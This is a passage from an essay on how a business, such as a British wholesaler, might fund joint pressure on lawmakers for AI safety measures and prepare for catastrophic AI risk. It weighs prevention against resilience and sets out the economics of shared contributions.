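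Mengesha accepts that prevention is still the best use of money against existential risk, but doubts that it is enough on its own. Even 99% reliable prevention would be unlikely to contain every failure. Developers' safety policies already concentrate on prevention, so extra effort on responding to failures may achieve more. A society that can't absorb any failure also has to rely entirely on prevention, which will sometimes fail.

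The objection that preparation breeds complacency is harder to answer. The bank executives KPMG surveyed were very confident that they could handle AI disruption, though many had barely tested for it, and a company with a detailed continuity plan may stop worrying in the same way. But a company that has calculated that an attack would cost it £5.7m can take that figure to its member of parliament. I know of no study that measures which effect is larger for AI.

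These replies leave one part of the objection unanswered. Each organisation's calculation leaves out unsurvivable outcomes, so if every organisation spends only what its own calculation justifies, none spends anything on preventing the worst. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that society significantly underinvests in reducing existential risk from AI, even on fairly conservative assumptions, though its results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk.

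### A small budget for joint pressure

Trying to make a catastrophe less likely looks hopeless for one company but much more promising for a large group. If the wholesaler spends £1,000 a year alone, it has to cut the yearly chance of a £5.7m loss by about 1 in 5,700 to break even. If 1,000 organisations with the same exposure each spend £1,000 a year, the required cut is the same, but they have £1m a year to achieve it. That would pay for a few specialists who can read a developer's safety report and draft a clause for a bill.

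The difficulty is getting everyone to pay. Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) show that people who can be harmed by one another's carelessness spend too little on reducing the shared danger when they can't coordinate. Mengesha cites experiments using climate change games, in which players lose heavily unless the group contributes enough. When players don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among those who want to cooperate, because each expects the others to hold back.

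Conditional pledges should help a trade association with this, because members pay only if, say, 70% of them sign up. It should also help to campaign for something definite, such as independent audits or prompt reporting of incidents, instead of "safe AI". MIT's summary argues that voluntary action by developers is not enough and that rules need to be enforced, as they are for aviation and medicines. It notes that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most established frameworks.

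Lawmakers may be ready to listen. The experts in the 2026 forecasts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

The case for paying is stronger than it looks from the company's accounts, because its owners and staff would also die in an extinction. The more likely people are to die, the more they will pay for each small reduction in that chance, since money they don't live to spend is worth little to them. Economists call this the "dead-anyway effect". A £1,000 contribution would cost less than 1% as much as the telephone rota, so the company can afford both.

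In June 2026 the American government suspended foreign customers' access to Fable and Mythos under export-control rules. A British wholesaler that campaigns for governments to have the power to halt dangerous models could lose access in a similar way, so it should also ask them to give customers notice whenever the danger allows it.
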